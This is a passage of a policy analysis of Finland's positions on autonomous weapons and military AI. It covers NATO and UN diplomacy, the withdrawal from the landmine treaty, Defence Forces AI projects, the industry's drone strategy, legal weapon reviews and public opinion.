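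NATO members have no shared position on autonomous weapons that they could press on Finland. Sixteen of the alliance's 32 members signed the statement that Brazil read out in 2025, including all five Nordic countries, Germany, France, Italy and Spain. The United States, the United Kingdom, Poland and Estonia did not. Germany and France are pushing for regulation, according to Creutz, while Estonia objects to a treaty. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, the United States wanted experts to spend more time working out how IHL applies, under a mandate lasting several years.

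Finland would probably have joined the American declaration even if it had stayed out of NATO. Haavisto had already called a politically binding text the best available option in 2021, and the declaration was such a text. Finland had also belonged to the group that coordinated preparations for a Dutch conference on responsible military AI in early 2023, before it joined NATO. But membership perhaps sped up the decision. Finland joined the declaration six months after it joined NATO, and a new member may well have been keen to support its most powerful ally.

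The Finnish Stop Killer Robots network (Suomen Stop Killer Robots -verkosto) sees the 2024 foreign policy report as a worrying shift from taking the initiative on regulation towards developing and deploying weapons responsibly. It cites a passage where the government says it wants to make it possible to use new technologies in developing Finland's defence. In a footnote, it adds that Finland's policy follows the American declaration, which is not legally binding and, in the network's view, is not clearly aimed at limiting autonomous weapons.

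The network is right about the emphasis. Haavisto's 2021 answer contains nothing about protecting Finland's own use of the technology, whereas Valtonen wanted rules that would allow the use of AI and autonomy in lawful weapons. But the network overstates its case when it says that the report contains no direct call for a ban or limits, because the network later quotes the government's statement that nobody should develop weapons wholly beyond human control. The resemblance to the American text does not establish that NATO was the cause, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the change of government also came between the two ministers' answers.

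Of these three events, the war is the most convincing explanation for the new emphasis. In June 2023, while the old government was still in office, Finland's Foreign Ministry wrote that conditions for progress in arms control had become poor, particularly because of the invasion, and that security policy now stressed defence and deterrence. A government that expects to need new weapons will want rules that allow them. Fear of Russia also led Finland to join NATO, so some of the apparent effect of membership may be due to the war.

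Fear of Russia still does not determine a country's position on a treaty. The Baltic states, Poland and Romania have abstained in First Committee votes on autonomous weapons. Creutz suggests they probably did so to keep all their options open against Russia. But Finland, which has a long border with Russia, voted for the Austrian resolution and signed the Brazilian statement. The change of government explains even less about Finland's position on legal form, because Valtonen's position stayed close to Haavisto's.

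Finland's own explanation for preferring a flexible form, given in 2021, 2023 and 2024, is that rules achieve little if the countries that make the weapons stay outside them. This reason predates both the war and Finland's NATO membership. It also suits a country that wants to keep developing such weapons, and in 2024 Finland openly said the rules must allow for national self-defence. But what happened to Finland's commitment on landmines makes the argument hard to dismiss as an excuse.

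### The landmine treaty as a comparison

Finland joined the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, in 2012 and destroyed more than a million of them. Its withdrawal took effect on 10 January 2026. In the First Committee speech in which it supported the GGE's work, Finland said it was leaving because of its defence needs, its long border with Russia and Russia's absence from the convention. It promised to keep all mines in storage in peacetime and said it did not encourage other states to leave. Zaghloul (2026) reports in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* that the Finnish Defence Forces are preparing to buy a million new mines, with about 100 million euros set aside and contracts expected by the end of 2027.

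Finland justified this reversal by citing Russia's conduct, not obligations to NATO. It has not reversed its position on autonomous weapons in the same way, but a treaty on them without Russia would again leave Finland bound by rules that its most dangerous neighbour had refused.

Such a treaty might still be easier to keep than the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines altogether. The rules Finland proposes would let an army use an autonomous drone as long as people had limited its targets, area and time in advance.

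## What the defence sector says about AI and what it is building

Finnish authorities make almost the same case for military AI at home and at the United Nations. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on AI in the military domain, and Finland (2025) replied on 11 April. The reply's paragraph on military benefits follows the Ministry of Defence's Defence Report of December 2024 nearly word for word. According to both documents, AI and other new technology let armed forces process more information, understand the situation better, decide faster, and strike more precisely and from further away. They also say that remotely operated and autonomous systems will change how wars are fought, and that a technological edge can make up for smaller numbers.

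The argument about numbers matters a great deal in Finland, which has 5.6 million people and borders Russia. In its report on the government's defence plans, *Betänkande FsUB 5/2025 rd* (2025), Parliament's defence committee (Försvarsutskottet) agreed with experts that Finland could not sustain a war of attrition against an enemy with more soldiers and weapons that reach the whole country. Finnish forces would have to know where the enemy is, move quickly, hit precisely, and leave many decisions to local commanders. They would also need equipment that works in the cold, in poor visibility and where satellite links are unreliable. Unreliable links are an argument for autonomy, because a drone that needs constant instructions is of little use without a connection.

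The committee's main evidence came from the war in Ukraine. Experts told it that drones caused more than two thirds of Russian soldiers' losses. The committee described the widespread use of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. Because people steer these drones, their success is a stronger reason to buy drones in general than to buy autonomous ones. The experts also said that new technology had not replaced artillery and other traditional weapons.

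### The risks Finland names

In its UN submission, Finland discusses risks at greater length than benefits, but hardly any of the risks concern weapons. It warns that AI makes cyberattacks and disinformation more effective, that people already use AI to influence elections, and that confidential information needs better protection. It also warns that hostile operations in peacetime may blur the line between war and peace. Finland mentions new weapons technologies once, in a list of issues that also includes critical raw materials.

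Finland did not discuss the risk that software recommending targets to an officer could mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one, or that officers could approve its suggestions without checking them. This is partly because the General Assembly had asked for views on areas other than LAWS. But such software is not an autonomous weapon, since the officer makes the decision, so it was well within the scope of the question.

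The UN version of the Defence Report's passage on technological edge also leaves out the final sentence, which states that the "ethical and judicial challenges" of AI and several other technologies must be resolved. Finland did call elsewhere in the submission for respect for IHL and for national rules on responsible use, so it was not denying that legal problems exist. But other governments learned less from the submission about the problems of using AI in combat than about Finland's worries over hackers.

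### What the Defence Forces are developing

According to the Defence Report, the Defence Forces will research and develop unmanned, remotely controlled and autonomous systems that can monitor and acquire targets and disrupt and destroy enemy forces and facilities. The government wants all the services and other public authorities to benefit from them. In the Finnish summary, it adds that the forces can use the systems in different operating environments, a term it applies to land, sea, air, cyberspace and space.

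This description leaves open how much the machines will decide for themselves. The listed abilities are those of the group as a whole, so an autonomous aircraft might only search for targets while a pilot on the ground controls the armed one. But the government's exception for weapons without a constant communications link would be pointless if a person steered every armed drone.

Much of the planned AI is for other purposes. The Defence Forces intend to use it for analysis and daily office work, which will require them to reorganise and to assign and train staff. They also plan a command system built around data and networks, and better ways of finding moving targets for long-range weapons. The government does not say in that passage that AI will find the targets, but the Defence Forces' newer data and AI strategy covers using AI to handle large volumes of data from sensors and satellites,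 according to the defence news site Nordic Defence Sector. A system that turned such data into lists of targets could influence many more strikes than a single autonomous drone, but rules on LAWS would not apply to it as long as officers chose what to attack.

The strategy dates from 2025, and the Defence Forces have been building an organisation around it. That year they began working with NestAI, a Finnish company chaired by the entrepreneur Peter Sarlin. Defence Industry Europe's *Finnish Defence Forces to advance AI capabilities through strategic partnership with NestAI* says the company specialises in intelligent unmanned systems and in command and control. Nordic Defence Sector quoted General Janne Jaakkola, the Chief of Defence, as saying that the forces should "strive to be pioneers in this area within our main task".

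The Defence Forces have since opened an AI centre with the IT company Digia as a partner (Prus, *Finnish Defence Forces launch AI Centre of Excellence with Digia as partner*). Its staff work in several parts of the country, but its core is at the Command Systems School in Riihimäki, in southern Finland. According to Nordic Defence Sector, a separate innovation unit, which the forces planned to have fully running in 2026, connects them with companies and universities and is meant to get new technology into use faster than ordinary procurement does. The centre and the partnership do not prove that Finland has an autonomous system ready to attack targets, but NestAI's speciality suggests that the work may go well beyond office software.

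Most of the large sums are going to conventional equipment. Finland's defence spending in 2025 was about 7.3 billion euros, or 2.5 per cent of GDP, by the committee's figures. The Army needs to replace ageing tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and artillery. The government expects the renewal of land defence to last until the end of the 2030s and to cost at least as much as the current Air Force and Navy programmes combined, which include F-35 fighters and four new corvettes. Drone purchases will have to compete with these programmes for funding.

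### What parliament's defence committee wants

In 2025 the committee thought the Defence Forces were doing too little on drone warfare. It wanted them to commit considerably more resources, though it named no sum, and to develop drones with Ukraine, Finnish companies and research institutes. It also wanted everyone from individual conscripts to large units to train with drones. Because drones quickly become obsolete, the committee wanted Finnish factories to be able to increase production rapidly in a crisis.

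The committee said Finland has not been good at adopting military innovations quickly. It found the reasons understandable, since weapons in the field must be reliable and safe for the soldiers using them, but it asked the Defence Forces to pay special attention to the problem.

The committee said far less about rules. It noted that the government stressed the need for international regulation of AI and autonomous weapons, and that the Defence Report covered decisions on lethal force more thoroughly than the foreign policy report had, but it gave no opinion of its own on either point.

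A year later the same committee was more ambitious about AI. In Puolustusvaliokunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto PuVL 10/2026 vp* (2026), a statement of 3 June on the government's foreign policy update, it argued that AI was a strategic matter, like energy and defence. It said the United States dominated the basic models, cloud infrastructure and venture capital, and China was building its own industry with state support, while Europe had concentrated on regulation and managing risks. Without its own technology, Europe was increasingly likely to end up using systems developed elsewhere. The committee thought Finland could become a leader in using AI for cyber security and defence.

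The committee was more cautious about drones than before. It wrote that their importance had grown rapidly but that their effect should be judged as part of a wider set of military capabilities, and it put more emphasis on defending against them. In its statement, the committee named autonomous systems as one of the things AI makes possible in modern war. It did not discuss limits on them.

The opposition's two dissenting opinions do not mention AI or autonomous weapons either. Social Democrats and a Green member signed one, and a Left Alliance member wrote the other. All of them objected to the government's nuclear weapons policy, and the Left Alliance member also objected to much of its foreign policy, including the withdrawal from the landmine treaty. Members of the Left Alliance and the Greens had pressed ministers on a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2021 and 2023, but by 2026 the parties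 most likely to object to these weapons were evidently focused on other issues.

### What industry wants to build

Finnish companies set out their own aims in the *Finnish Drone Strategy* (2025) of PIA, the association of Finland's defence and aerospace industries. The strategy's working group included people from Nokia, the arms manufacturer Patria, the state research centre VTT and the Defence Forces. Jyri Kosola, the Defence Forces' member, also gave evidence to the defence committee in 2025, as did PIA's secretary general. The committee and the industry both wanted more domestic production, which is unsurprising given this overlap.

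PIA wants Finland to be the best country in the world for developing drones and doing business with them by 2030. It thinks Finnish companies could earn at least hundreds of millions of euros a year from a global market that forecasters expect to be worth 50 to 250 billion euros by then. Its strategy covers civilian and military drones that operate in the air, on land and in water.

In the strategy, PIA proposes a five-year national programme, more research funding, and a fleet of drones that several public authorities could share. It also wants places to test drones in Arctic weather and under electronic attack, such as an open-pit mine where engineers could jam satellite navigation.

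PIA's research priorities include machine learning for "autonomous target recognition and adaptive mission execution", software for coordinating swarms, and navigation without satellites. It expects people to move from operating single machines to commanding fleets. They would assess the situation, give orders and supervise, while the machines divided the tasks among themselves and determined where, how and when to carry them out.

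This could fit within the mission framework Finland described to the UN. If an officer ordered ten drones to destroy the artillery in one valley within an hour, the drones could divide the guns among themselves without changing their targets, area or time limit. But PIA also wants drones that adapt to the mission and respond to threats in real time. If they followed a retreating gun out of the valley, a human would have to approve the change. Engineers would therefore have to build the limits into the software so that the drones adapt only within them.

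PIA does not discuss this. Its discussion of regulation covers aviation safety, permits, cyber security and export rules, but not IHL. An industry strategy that covers farm drones as well as weapons may not need to explain the laws of war, but companies make design decisions early, and it is easier to build a geographical limit into a drone from the start than to add one after an army complains.

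Exports make the design even more important. PIA wants manufacturers to consider foreign markets from the first stages of development and to make separate export versions where necessary. The defence committee also regards exports as essential, because Finnish orders alone cannot sustain the industry. A Finnish commander can be told to limit an autonomous drone to a small area and a short time, but a foreign buyer may not set the same limits. Finland could refuse an export licence or require limits that users cannot remove, but the committee's concern was to keep Finnish licensing in line with practice in other EU countries such as Sweden.

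### Published rules and stated intentions

The Ministry of Defence's *Strategic guidelines for developing AI-solutions*, published in August 2020, defines AI as technology that lets machines perform tasks that previously required human intelligence. It suggests that "support intelligence" would often be a better name, because AI systems at the time could do only narrow tasks that people had set in advance. That was a sensible description of a program that sorts maintenance records, but it does not suit a drone that finds and attacks a tank. AI has also become far more general since 2020.

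The consultancy Reaktor says it helped develop Finland's approach. *The Finnish Defence Forces*, a project page on Reaktor's website, describes four months of interviews, workshops and research with senior security officials. The project produced a model for examining AI ethics and a set of strategic guidelines, probably the same document as the ministry's, since the titles are almost identical. Reaktor has an interest in presenting its work well. An ethics model makes a difference only if the people who order and use the systems have to apply it and can stop a project that fails it.

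NATO gave its members a more specific standard in October 2021, a year and a half before Finland joined. Its six principles for the responsible use of military AI are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Governability includes being able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An operator cannot do that to a drone that has lost its radio link, so Finland would need drones that can detect their own faults and stop. The principles are politically but not legally binding.

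Finland is a party to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 of the protocol obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe a procedure or require the state to publish its conclusions, so outsiders often cannot tell how strict a review was.

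Drones will make these reviews harder because a software update can change what a drone recognises as a target, whereas an artillery shell works the same way for decades. PIA argues that Finland should not stockpile complete drones that will soon be obsolete, and should design drones so that engineers can keep updating the software during a war. That makes military sense, but if engineers release a new version every week, somebody has to decide which versions need a new legal review, and the pressure to skip it will be greatest when the fighting is worst. Finland's 2024 call for states to reduce risks at every stage would, if applied seriously, mean testing and reviewing important updates as well as the original weapon.

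The defence sector's other statements are mostly about intentions. In its 2025 submission, Finland said it had committed itself to developing and using military AI responsibly and in accordance with international law, much as it had done by joining the US-led declaration in 2023. It called national principles and standards important but did not mention its own 2020 guidelines. The Defence Forces' wish to be pioneers is also an ambition, and it gives drone designers no rule about what a machine may decide.

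### What the public was asked

In the Finnish Red Cross's 2024 survey, two thirds of respondents opposed letting machines kill without human intervention. The government could claim that these plans are consistent with that view, since it also says that a human must always decide to use lethal force.

The difference lies in what respondents understood by human intervention. Someone who pictured an officer approving every shot would object to a drone that keeps hunting for tanks after its radio has failed, while someone who thought the officer's order to launch was enough might accept it. The result is good evidence that most Finns would support a ban on weapons wholly outside human control. A pollster would have to describe the drone, the limits on its mission and the loss of its radio link to find out whether they oppose what the Defence Forces may build.
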